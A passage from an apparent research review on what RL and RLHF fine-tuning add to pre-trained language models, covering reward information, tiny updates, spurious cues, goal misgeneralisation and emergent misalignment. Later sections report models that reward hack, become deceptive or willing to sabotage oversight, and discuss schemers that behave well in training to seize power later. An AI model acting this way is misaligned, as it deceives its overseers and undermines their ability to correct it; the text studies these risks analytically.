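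Here $p$ is the probability of an aligned answer, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ are the next-token distributions within aligned and misaligned answers. Suppose $p = 0.9$ and both kinds of answer start with any of ten words, each equally likely. The force is −0.08, a mild push away from alignment. If every aligned answer instead starts with the same word, the force is −0.89. With ten words for each kind and $p = 0.1$, the force is +0.08, which pushes a misaligned model towards alignment.

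Huang and colleagues could not measure these forces in full-sized models, but they tested for their predicted effects. Models with 2 to 8 billion parameters returned quickly to their starting behaviour from both safe and misaligned states, no matter how long the first stage of fine-tuning had lasted. Safety training on a fixed template wore off faster than training on varied answers, even when the later data had nothing to do with safety.

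Huang and colleagues also found that earlier training had a lasting effect. They trained models towards one behaviour, reversed the training until the score was back near its original level, and then repeated the first stage. Models that had spent longer in the first stage learned faster the second time, even though all started the repeat from similar scores. A behaviour that has vanished from a model's answers can therefore still take little training to restore, and the distance from the pre-trained model's behaviour does not show how much training is needed. Huang and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, with limited data, and left RLHF and DPO to future work.

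### The need for a measure fixed in advance

Explanations based on relative simplicity can easily become circular. If RLHF makes a model polite, someone can say that politeness was simple because pre-training had supplied it. But pre-training also supplied rudeness, so they could have given the same explanation if the model had become rude. *[ASoT] Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior* (Jozdien, 2022) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why an early fine-tuned version of GPT-3 gave evasive answers when asked whether bugs are real. On this account, fine-tuning on polite, neutral text shifted and narrowed the range of worlds the model imitated to ones where people talk that way. Jozdien tentatively extends the idea to RLHF, but worries that it might explain too much.

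The change also weakens the link with the free energy formula, which leaves out the prior because its contribution becomes negligible with enough data. RLHF has little data and a very informative prior. With 33,000 examples, about the number of InstructGPT's comparison prompts, reducing the learning coefficient by 20 lowers the free energy by about 208 nats. If each additional bit halves the prior probability, the random codebook's 708,000 bits raise it by about 491,000 nats. The prior from pre-training could then determine the outcome, and a theorem about large $n$ would be of little use in predicting it.

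To make predictions, the loss-and-simplicity account needs a measure of what is simple for the pre-trained model, and researchers must choose that measure before they see the result of training. They could use program length, but the shortest known program gives only an upper bound, which cannot rank behaviours reliably. If the shortest known programs for two behaviours take 4,000 and 6,000 bits, a better search might reverse the order. Excess description length is computable, but it depends on the optimiser and on the examples researchers choose to represent each behaviour. Activations from before fine-tuning have predicted later alignment scores, but that correlation does not show that the favoured behaviour was simpler. Another candidate is extractability, which measures how easily a feature can be read from a model's internal representations.

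A usable measure of simplicity would also have to distinguish the helpful AI from the one that pretends to be helpful. The prompts for the two differ by only a few words, so their lengths are nearly the same, but their prior probabilities could differ greatly. A score on ordinary requests would not distinguish the two AIs, because both would answer those well.

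## How much information does reinforcement learning add to a model?

If a pre-trained model already contains most of what an assistant needs, reinforcement learning should add little, and its changes should fit in few bits. Researchers have measured the information in the rewards, the bits in the change to the weights, and how far the model's outputs move. These quantities can differ enormously, since a one-bit switch can change every answer a model gives. Nearly all the measurements come from RLVR on mathematics, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

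### Bits per response

A next-token loss gives a model a signal at every token, while a right-or-wrong reward gives it at most one bit per response. Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates the difference. At the start of pre-training, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, the amount needed to pick one from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Later, when the model predicts most tokens fairly well, each token provides about 3 bits. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before its reward gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in late pre-training. On tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is another 100 times lower.

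Ord suspects that reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model greatly on narrow tasks but adds little breadth. He also notes that these figures are upper limits, that some bits are more valuable than others, and that rewards for partial success can provide more than one bit.

A reward often provides less than one bit per response. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, points out that a reward is informative only if the outcome is uncertain. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the reward provides at most $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits, whereas seeing the correct answer provides $-\log_2 p$ bits. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, the reward provides at most 0.0002 bits and the correct answer 16.6. At 1%, the figures are 0.08 and 6.6, and at 50% both are 1. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds fairly often, which Patel thinks explains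 why it seems only to bring out abilities the model already had.

Counting rewards also gives an upper limit on how much information a training run can add, by the same reasoning as in prequential coding. Someone with the pre-trained model, the prompts, the training program and its random seeds can regenerate the first batch of responses. If they also receive the rewards for that batch, they can repeat the update and generate the next batch, and so on until they have the trained model. Given what they started with, the trained model's description length is therefore at most one bit per response, however many weights have changed.

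In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines used similar accounting to predict how small an update could be. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and adds to each one the product of two thin matrices. Training changes only the thin matrices. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 competition problems with 32 responses each, so the rewards held at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA update has 3 million parameters, which should be ample, and it performed as well as training all the weights. But in supervised fine-tuning on larger datasets, small LoRA updates did worse once they ran out of capacity.

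### Learning with 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for the smallest update that would still work. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the directions in which $W$ acts most strongly, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, each of which scales a fixed pattern of changes to the weights. Several weight matrices can share the same $v_i$, so the whole update can be as small as one number.

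The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward for the exact answer and no KL penalty. The supervised runs used the next-token loss on worked answers. The table shows percentage accuracy on the test problems.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
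| 120 | 95 | 84 |

How much the model gained is unclear. The paper's text gives the model's accuracy before training as 76%, so training 13 parameters would have added 15 points. But its results table lists 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a version with 3 billion parameters. If 88.2% is right, reinforcement learning added about 3 points and supervised fine-tuning made the model worse. The 88.2% comes from another team's evaluation, so different test conditions may explain the discrepancy.

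Harder problems left more room for improvement. When Morris and colleagues trained the same model on competition mathematics, its average score over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when they trained 13 parameters, and to 53.2% when they trained 196. Training all 7.6 billion parameters gave 55.2%, but the 40.3% and 55.2% figures also come from the other team.

The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four responses to each and three passes through the data, for a total of 90,000 responses and at most 90,000 bits of reward. The update consists of 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits, which is 0.2% of that limit. A model that is right 91% of the time gets only about 0.44 bits from each reward, but that still adds up to about 39,000 bits, far more than the update could store. A shortage of reward information therefore cannot have limited this run.

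The 208 bits are enough to reconstruct the update only if one already has the model, the method and the random matrices. The number of bits needed also depends on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pre-training. Larger models needed fewer parameters. This fits the idea of measuring description length relative to a pre-trained model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and had to change only its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

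### Are reward bits worth more?

A worked solution contains many choices of wording and layout that do not affect whether it is correct, but the next-token loss trains a model to learn all of them. A reward depends only on success, so features that help the model succeed correlate with high rewards, while the effects of other features tend to average out over many responses. Morris and colleagues use this to explain why supervised fine-tuning needs more capacity. Patel similarly concedes that the bits from rewards are few but valuable.

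This argument answers part of Ord's concern. A model may improve quickly on the rewarded task despite receiving few bits if nearly all of them are about that task. But it then learns little about anything else, so his doubts about breadth remain.

In the GSM8K comparison, reinforcement learning trained the model on its own solutions, while supervised fine-tuning used solutions it had not written, so the comparison does not show that the reward caused the difference in results. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own outputs might have a different outcome.

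*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports an experiment that separates the two factors better. The researchers trained a teacher by RLVR with a large LoRA update. They then trained a student with a TinyLoRA update to generate its own responses and match the teacher's probabilities at every token. In mathematics, the student's rewards during training were 10% higher than those of a model trained directly on rewards with an update of the same size. A signal at every token can therefore work better than a reward even in a tiny update, at least when the student generates the text. The improvement still originated in rewards, however, because the teacher was trained on them.

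The argument that the bits are valuable is weaker for RLHF, because human judgements are noisy. If both options are equally likely to be chosen and labelers agree about 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, one labeler's choice gives only about 0.15 bits of information about another's. Some of the remaining information may reflect one person's taste, or features such as length that a reward model can mistake for quality.

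Excess description length is the extra loss a model has before it learns a pattern. Donoway and colleagues designed it to distinguish eliciting an ability the model already has from teaching a new one. It has no direct equivalent for reinforcement learning, but it could help test why the supervised runs did badly. If supervised fine-tuning uses a small update to learn wording, its excess description length should be clearly positive even when accuracy hardly improves.

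### Short updates and new prompts

The size of an update also limits how badly it can overfit. The study of RLVR with a teacher and student proves that, for rewards of 0 or 1,

$$R \ge \hat R - \Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $R$ is the average reward on new prompts from the same source, $\hat R$ is the average on $m$ training prompts with $n$ responses each, and $C$ is the compressed size of the update in bits. The proof uses a prior that gives shorter updates a higher probability.

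With 500,000 prompts, 64 responses to each and $\delta=0.05$, an update of 11,400 bits, or about 1.4 kilobytes, has a penalty of 0.10, so a model that is right on 80% of training prompts should be right on at least 70% of new ones. An update 500 times larger would have a penalty above 2, which is too large to guarantee anything about accuracy on new prompts. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a summary by the project's sponsor, reports that even the smallest ordinary LoRA update is more than 500 times the budget.

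The researchers tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The compressed students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the starting model's measured accuracy. Small updates can therefore work outside mathematics, although all four tasks had answers that a program could check.

This formula combines fit with description length, as the loss-and-simplicity account does. It shows which updates are sure to generalise, but it doesn't imply that training tends to produce them. The researchers had to keep the update small themselves, and training a small update directly on rewards worked less well than first searching with a larger one.

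### Distance from the starting model

How far a model's outputs move is separate from how large the update is. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. The models kept most of their performance on unrelated benchmarks, whereas supervised fine-tuning to the same level on the new task made them lose much more. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much earlier performance a model lost, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 for small image classifiers and 0.71 for the language models.

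To find out why reinforcement learning stayed closer to the starting model, the team compared four methods on the science questions. GRPO and a simpler method that learned only from correct answers trained on the model's own responses and stayed close to the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO (a method similar to DPO that compares correct answers with wrong ones) trained on fixed responses and moved further away. The source of the responses therefore mattered more than whether the model learned from wrong answers.

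For a single prompt, the always-correct policy closest to the starting model removes the wrong responses and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. If the starting model succeeds with probability $p$, every correct response becomes $1/p$ times more likely, so the KL divergence is $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 2 bits for a success rate of 25% and 0.4 bits for 76%.

Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning reaches the closest such policy. Their analysis treats training as repeatedly filtering the policy's responses and refitting the policy to those that remain. Ordinary gradient steps may behave differently. In Bu and colleagues' analysis of RLVR, easy correct paths became more likely at the expense of hard ones.

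A change that keeps a model close to its starting point can also take more bits to describe than one that moves it far away. Suppose a model answers an English question in French once in a million attempts. Making it always do so adds about 20 bits of KL divergence per response, but the instruction "Answer in French." takes only 136 bits to write and covers every prompt. Now suppose the model gets 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions right half the time. Correcting those answers adds only 1 bit of KL divergence on each of those questions and none elsewhere, but listing the corrections takes 1,000 bits. A preference for small KL divergence would therefore favour the corrections, even though the switch to French has a shorter description.

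Reinforcement learning can change many of a model's weights. Earlier work had found that it leaves most of them untouched, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this in their own runs to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds away very small changes. When they used 32-bit numbers, the models performed equally well and the changes were no longer sparse. The updates also had full rank, so no low-rank update could reproduce them exactly. Morris and colleagues showed that a very short update can work, but ordinary training doesn't usually produce one.

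### Which tokens change

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) went through a starting model's responses token by token and compared its first choice with that of the same model after RLVR on mathematics. In four pairs of models, the first choices differed at about 1% to 4% of positions. The trained model's choice fell outside the starting model's five most likely tokens at no more than 0.12% of positions. The differences were mostly at points where the starting model was uncertain how to continue.

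The team then had the starting model write answers, but replaced its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. Because both models always chose their most likely token, this procedure reproduced the trained model's answers. The exact match in accuracy was therefore inevitable, though Akgül and colleagues take it as evidence that these few tokens cause the whole improvement. A more informative test used the trained model's choices only where the starting model was uncertain, whether or not the two disagreed. This recovered the full improvement for one pair of models and much of it for the others.

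A change that affects few tokens can still take many bits to describe. If training alters 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer, specifying their positions takes about 141 bits, and choosing each replacement from four alternatives takes another 40. Describing unrelated changes to a thousand such answers would take about 181,000 bits. The update can have a short description only if the same rule accounts for the changes in many answers.

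Akgül and colleagues found some evidence of such a rule. They trained LoRA updates to imitate the RLVR models on only 100 problems, and the updates matched the models' accuracy on two benchmarks. The updates contained 0.27% to 0.49% of each model's parameters, or about 20 million for a model with seven billion. This is a much looser limit than 208 bits.

A training method without reinforcement learning gives a tighter limit on the information that correct answers provide. The method samples 20 responses to each of 150 problems, keeps 50 problems with both correct and wrong responses, and trains on the uncertain tokens. Checking the 3,000 responses gives at most 3,000 bits, not counting the checks used to choose settings. This training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29.8% to 50.2% on MATH-500, compared with 49.6% after a full GRPO run. Training only on correct responses reached 39.8%, so knowing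 which responses were wrong accounted for about half the gain.

### What this implies for human preferences

An update that adds little information can still make a large difference to what a model does. A program containing the rules of Go and a method for learning through self-play can be short, but running such programs has produced superhuman players. Description length does not count the computation needed to produce them. Similarly, if a pre-trained model gives equal weight to two characters, one bit is enough to choose between them, although the choice may affect every later answer.

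Nobody appears to have measured how many bits preference training adds to a model, but the argument about replaying a training run gives an upper limit. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ignoring ties, a ranking of four responses carries at most $\log_2 4! \approx 4.6$ bits, and a ranking of nine at most 18.5. All the rankings together therefore held at most about 150,000 bits if labelers always ranked four responses, and about 610,000 if they always ranked nine.

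Someone with the human rankings and everything else used in training could rebuild the reward model, then use its scores to repeat the reinforcement learning. The scores contain no human judgements beyond those in the rankings, though each may have many decimal places. This limit does not cover the earlier supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors' written answers supplied information at every token.

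*Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) examines whether the weight changes from preference training divide into components with different roles. This concerns the structure of the changes, not how many bits they need. The paper also cites work on RLVR arguing that the size and sparsity of an update are not enough to explain what training has changed.

Like RLVR, RLHF trains on the policy's own responses, so it may also tend to keep the model close to its starting point. Training with SimPO, which uses a preference loss, moved the model further away, but it used fixed responses, and its pairs came from science questions with right and wrong answers instead of from human preferences.

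The theorem about the closest successful policy does not cover RLHF either, because a reward model gives graded scores. Without a KL penalty, only the highest-scoring responses are optimal, and the starting model may be very unlikely to produce them. If a prompt has one such response, with initial probability $10^{-15}$, the optimal policy is about 50 bits from the starting model. How close an RLHF policy stays to the starting model therefore depends on the strength of the penalty and when training stops.

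## When several behaviours earn the same reward, does training choose the simplest?

Human feedback covers only a small part of the requests a model may receive, so many policies can earn the same reward in training and behave differently afterwards. The loss-and-simplicity account predicts that training will favour the simplest of them. Experiments often roughly support this prediction, because models tend to follow whichever cue they already detect or understand most easily. But only one experiment measured before training how simple the competing cues were, and it used a very small language model.

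In theory, the simpler of two policies with equal regret should be far more probable, because only the complexity term of the free energy formula separates them. If its learning coefficient is 20 lower, it is about $10^{60}$ times more probable after 1,000 trajectories and $10^{120}$ times more probable after a million. More training of the same kind would therefore strengthen the preference for the simpler policy, even if it is the wrong one.

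### Two cues that coincide

Cruz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to continue the openings of film reviews. The model earned a reward for writing something positive if the prompt contained a target cue, and for writing something negative if it didn't. In one version, the target cue was a rating of at least 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the spurious cue was the word "review" after the rating. When the two cues always appeared together, the model could earn full reward by following either.

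The set-up resembles the last stage of RLHF. The team used PPO with a KL penalty, and the reward came from a trained model, although that model classified sentiment rather than predicting which of two responses people prefer.

Before this training, Cruz and colleagues measured how easily GPT-2 could detect each cue. They trained a classifier to recognise the cue and calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the correct labels with the classifier's help. A cue that the classifier learns quickly needs fewer bits, and they call it more extractable.

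When the cues always appeared together in training, policies tended to follow the more extractable one. The team then added counter-examples, prompts with the spurious cue but not the target cue. The table shows the smallest tested share of counter-examples at which the policy earned a high reward on new counter-examples.

| Target cue | Spurious cue | Bits for target | Bits for spurious | Counter-examples needed |
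|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces | 159 | 897 | None |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 174 | 113 | 1% |
| Rating of 6 or more | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Hyphen at the start | 907 | 171 | 50% |

The account predicts this order, since a harder target needs more evidence. However, the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. With many counter-examples, the model in that task did badly on prompts containing both cues, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negatively whatever the prompt. This policy earns full reward on the counter-examples without counting spaces.

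The number of counter-examples needed also fits poorly with the simplest quantitative version of the account, in which every counter-example counts equally against the spurious cue and the number needed is proportional to the gap between the two code lengths. The gap in the last row is 12 times the gap in the second (736 bits against 61), but the number needed was more than 20 times as large, since 1% of counter-examples was enough in the second row and 20% was not enough in the last. The length of a code for recognising a cue may be a poor measure of the complexity of a policy that acts on it.

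Prompts with only the target cue gave mixed results. Training never included them, so even with counter-examples, the model could earn the same reward by writing positively whenever the target cue was present or only when both cues were. The first rule looks simpler, and in the rating task the model moved towards it as counter-examples increased, but in most other tasks it did not. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a separate response to each combination of cues it had seen. They also trained a small transformer on strings of digits. On target-only prompts with hard targets, it did worse than networks in earlier work had done after supervised fine-tuning. Extractability may therefore matter in both kinds of training but lead to different generalisation.

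The team discarded runs in which the policy failed on prompts with neither cue, and it tested only one pair of cues at a time. Results were similar on a task about toxicity instead of sentiment. They were also similar for a larger version of GPT-2, but the team reused the smaller model's code lengths there. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a modern language model.

### Tags that trigger a web search

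The closest later experiment rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for correct answers, so it is nearer to RLVR than to RLHF. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, with a web search and a Python interpreter available. They attached an irrelevant tag to every factual question. During training, "search when the question needs facts" and "search when the tag is present" therefore led to the same actions and reward.

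After training, the team added the tag to mathematics problems. When the tag looked like a web index entry, the model searched the web on 40.1% of GSM8K's school problems, compared with 0.9% without the tag.

Ease of detection doesn't seem to explain this. A tag that looked like computer code was also a short, fixed string, but when the factual questions carried it, it later raised searches on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 percentage points. The web-index tag already suggested searching, an association the model must have learned before this training began. So if "simple" means simple for the pre-trained model, it has to include what a cue means to the model as well as how easily the model can detect it. Yang and colleagues did not measure either property.

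The reverse shortcut did not form, as code-like tags on the mathematics problems produced little or no extra use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues point out that the model's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions during training but hardly improved on mathematics. A shortcut may form only when training is already reinforcing the behaviour involved, which a ranking of cues by simplicity would not reveal.

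They also varied what share of the questions with one of the tags called for a search. At 80%, the tag raised searches on hard mathematics problems by 11.7 points, but at 70% it had no effect. The free energy formula predicts sudden switches of this kind, but each setting had a single training run of only 30 steps, so the exact threshold is unreliable.

In a further run, Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that a judge model considered unnecessary. With this penalty, the two policies no longer earned the same reward, and searches triggered by the tag nearly disappeared.

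There is less evidence about preference training. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, which learns from responses marked as good or bad. Models often, but not always, did worse when the level of spurious correlation was 90% rather than 10%, and no method was best in every case.

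### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

In the best-known example of this problem, Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022 that an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game had learned instead to run to the end of the level, where the coin usually lay during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the reward was correct, because the agent was rewarded if and only if it collected the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

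According to Elliott and colleagues, Langosco's team suggested that the main cause was a bias towards simplicity. Running in one direction may be simpler than finding a coin. The game alone can't confirm this, because the agent would also have reached the end of the level more often than it found a coin anywhere else, which could also explain the behaviour.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when such a failure is possible. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can lose a substantial amount of reward there by pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may accept it. The proof shows only that training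 can end with the wrong policy, and it doesn't model any preference for simple policies.

The team also trained agents with PPO in three kinds of maze:

- A mouse had to reach a piece of cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. Standard training produced agents that went to the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere.
- The cheese usually lay on a dish, and the wrong goal was to go to the dish. Separating the two in 1% of levels was enough.
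- The mouse collected keys to open chests, and the wrong goal was to collect more keys than it needed. This again took about 10%.

The difference between the corner and the dish would make sense if training favours simple policies. The corner never moves, so an agent that goes there doesn't have to look for anything, whereas finding a dish may be about as complex as finding cheese. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not measure complexity, and the tasks differ in other ways. In Elliott and colleagues' grid, a simplified version of the corner task, complexity did rise as agents learned to find the cheese.

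A different choice of training levels can prevent many of these failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained the agent on levels chosen by an adversary, which searches for those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In the corner task, every version of this method worked when 1% of the training levels were distinguishing ones, while standard training failed. The method reduces the reward the wrong policy earns without changing how simple that policy is. In the task with keys, one version did worse than standard training because it estimated the shortfall badly.

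All these agents learned in simulated worlds from a fixed reward. A similar test of RLHF would require prompts on which a helpful policy and its likely substitutes answer differently, and reliable judgements of those answers.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Emergent misalignment raises the same question in language models. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code could learn to do only that, or become malicious in general. Both behaviours fit the training data, and models often learn the second.

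One explanation is that the general solution is simpler. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that the general solution is much easier to achieve than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. If "stability" means that small changes to the weights do little harm, it resembles a low learning coefficient, though the two measures need not agree. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also reports that broad misalignment usually grew with the logarithm of the improvement in training loss.

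*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* shows that a very small update can produce broad misalignment. The update was a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which changes a weight matrix by the product of just two vectors. But showing that simplicity selects the general solution would also require evidence that the narrow solution needs a larger update.

Those results all come from supervised fine-tuning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found broad misalignment after reinforcement learning too. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini using a language-model grader that rewarded either inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance, or insecure code. For several of these subjects, the training also led the model to give malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions.

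Reinforcement learning is a stricter test than supervised fine-tuning because the grader supplies only a number, whereas bad answers written by another model might carry traces of a malicious character that the trained model could copy. Wang and colleagues therefore call general misalignment "easy to specify" and suggest that the model may already represent it. This fits the idea of simplicity relative to a pre-trained model, but they did not measure how much harder a narrow solution would have been to specify.

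The starting model also seemed to matter more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, a version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary version, but the corresponding versions of GPT-4o showed no such gap after supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own responses.

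Studies of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, have given conflicting results. Wang and colleagues found that a model that learned to reward hack on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as an example of emergent misalignment from reinforcement learning with reward hacking. None of this work used a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences.

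Li and colleagues propose that misbehaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, an explanation that does not depend on a simple, general solution. They measured each test prompt's distance from the centre of the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's internal representations. After supervised fine-tuning, nearer prompts produced more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure may overstate how well distance predicts harm, because the team averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer.

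The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote advice datasets as code and the insecure-code dataset as advice, keeping the content the same. These changes of format reduced broad misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also found that in Olmo, the internal directions associated with misaligned answers were similar for bad medical and bad financial advice, with a cosine of 0.77, but unrelated for bad medical advice and insecure code, at −0.04. If training had found one simple solution, "be malicious", the directions should have been more alike across datasets, and misalignment should have depended less on format.

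*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but that most of the effect came from differences in response length. With lengths equalised, the model could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. The apparent ease of moving between two behaviours is therefore an uncertain sign that one is simpler, because it can depend on a superficial feature of the data.

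### When a simpler misaligned policy wins

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues and Elliott and colleagues draw a general argument for misalignment from the free energy formula. Suppose a misaligned policy has a learning coefficient lower than the aligned policy's by $\delta\lambda$, and a regret higher by $\delta G$. After $n$ trajectories, the idealised Bayesian learner prefers the misaligned policy as long as

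$$\delta\lambda > \frac{n}{\log n}\,\delta G$$

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state the condition for supervised learning, using loss instead of regret. Elliott and colleagues extend it to reinforcement learning.

The formula relates simplicity to the share of maze levels that distinguish the goals. Suppose, for illustration, that pursuing the wrong goal reduces reward by 0.6 in each episode on such a level, and that the policy pursuing it has a learning coefficient 200 lower than the policy pursuing the right goal. Assume also that complexity does not change with the mix of episodes.

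| Share of distinguishing episodes | Average regret | Episodes before the preference switches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 35,000 |
| 1% | 0.006 | 430,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0006 | 5.2 million |
| None | 0 | It never switches |

More data helps only if it includes cases that distinguish the two policies. If a developer makes these cases ten times more common, the switch happens slightly more than ten times sooner.

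Both teams give reasons to expect the misaligned policy to be simpler. Besides the many rules and exceptions in human values, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mention techniques that shrink a trained model to run on phones or robots. These techniques give up some performance to reduce complexity, which could make the problem worse. Elliott and colleagues consider an agent that trains in many different environments. The best policy would recognise each environment and act accordingly, but acquiring resources or control helps in most of them. A policy that always starts by acquiring them might earn slightly less reward but be simpler than one with a separate strategy for each environment.

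The argument depends heavily on this assumption about complexity, because the same formula favours alignment if the aligned policy is simpler. For an agent that starts from random weights, "go to the corner" is plausibly simpler than "find the cheese". A pre-trained language model, however, already represents honesty and helpfulness, so training it to act on them may not require a larger update than training it to act on a substitute.

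Elliott and colleagues also define misalignment as regret above some allowed amount, which treats the reward as correct. In RLHF, a policy could have no regret and still be misaligned because it has learned the flattery that its reward model rewards. Even a perfect optimiser with unlimited data would not remove this misalignment, and we need neither complexity nor the inequality to explain it.

### Would simplicity favour scheming?

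This reasoning is most contested when applied to scheming. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later to pursue a goal of its own. It can earn as much reward as an honest model, so reward alone may not rule it out.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses an argument by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger for expecting scheming. Hubinger imagines that a capable model consists of knowledge about the world, a procedure for making plans, and a goal. Every candidate model needs the first two, so they differ in complexity only through their goals. An aligned model must have the goal its developers intended, which may be complicated. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any would give it a reason to perform well in training. Training that favours simplicity can therefore select the simplest goal from an enormous range.

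Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but argues that the difference is tiny. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the difference, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to imitate an honest model. The honest goal adds complexity only in directing the model's behaviour towards a concept it already has.

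Carlsmith estimates how many extra parameters a more complex goal requires by imagining a numbered list of $2^{50}$ concepts, about a quadrillion. An efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average to pick one. At one parameter per bit, an average concept takes at most about 50 more parameters than the simplest one, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Scheming may also require machinery that an honest model doesn't need, for instance to work out when to misbehave. If that machinery takes 50 parameters, it cancels the advantage a schemer gets from having a simpler goal.

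A defender of Hubinger's argument could answer that the free energy formula depends on the absolute difference in complexity, whatever the size of the model. If each of the 50 parameters adds half a unit to the learning coefficient, the difference is 25, which makes the schemer about $10^{150}$ times more probable after a million trajectories with equal reward. But if scheming lowers the average reward by more than about 0.00035, perhaps because the model occasionally makes a mistake while planning, the honest policy has the lower free energy. Nobody knows whether gradient descent is sensitive to differences this small, whichever policy they favour.

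In their 2024 essay *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object to a related argument, that training will probably produce a schemer because so many different goals would lead to scheming. By the same reasoning, they say, neural networks should nearly always overfit, since far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new data than succeed. Networks often generalise well, so counting possible outcomes is a poor way to predict which one training will find. They also reject the idea that a network has a separate slot for its goal, which training could fill with almost anything.

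Their overfitting example works well against a pure counting argument but less well against Hubinger's appeal to simplicity. Networks may generalise because simple functions take up much more of parameter space than complex ones, as Mingard and colleagues' experiments suggest, and Hubinger could say that schemers benefit from the same bias. Carlsmith separates the two arguments for a similar reason. The existence of many possible schemers may make scheming likely, but it doesn't make any particular schemer's algorithm simple. The objection to a separate goal slot is more damaging to Hubinger's argument, because his comparison assumes that only the goal changes.

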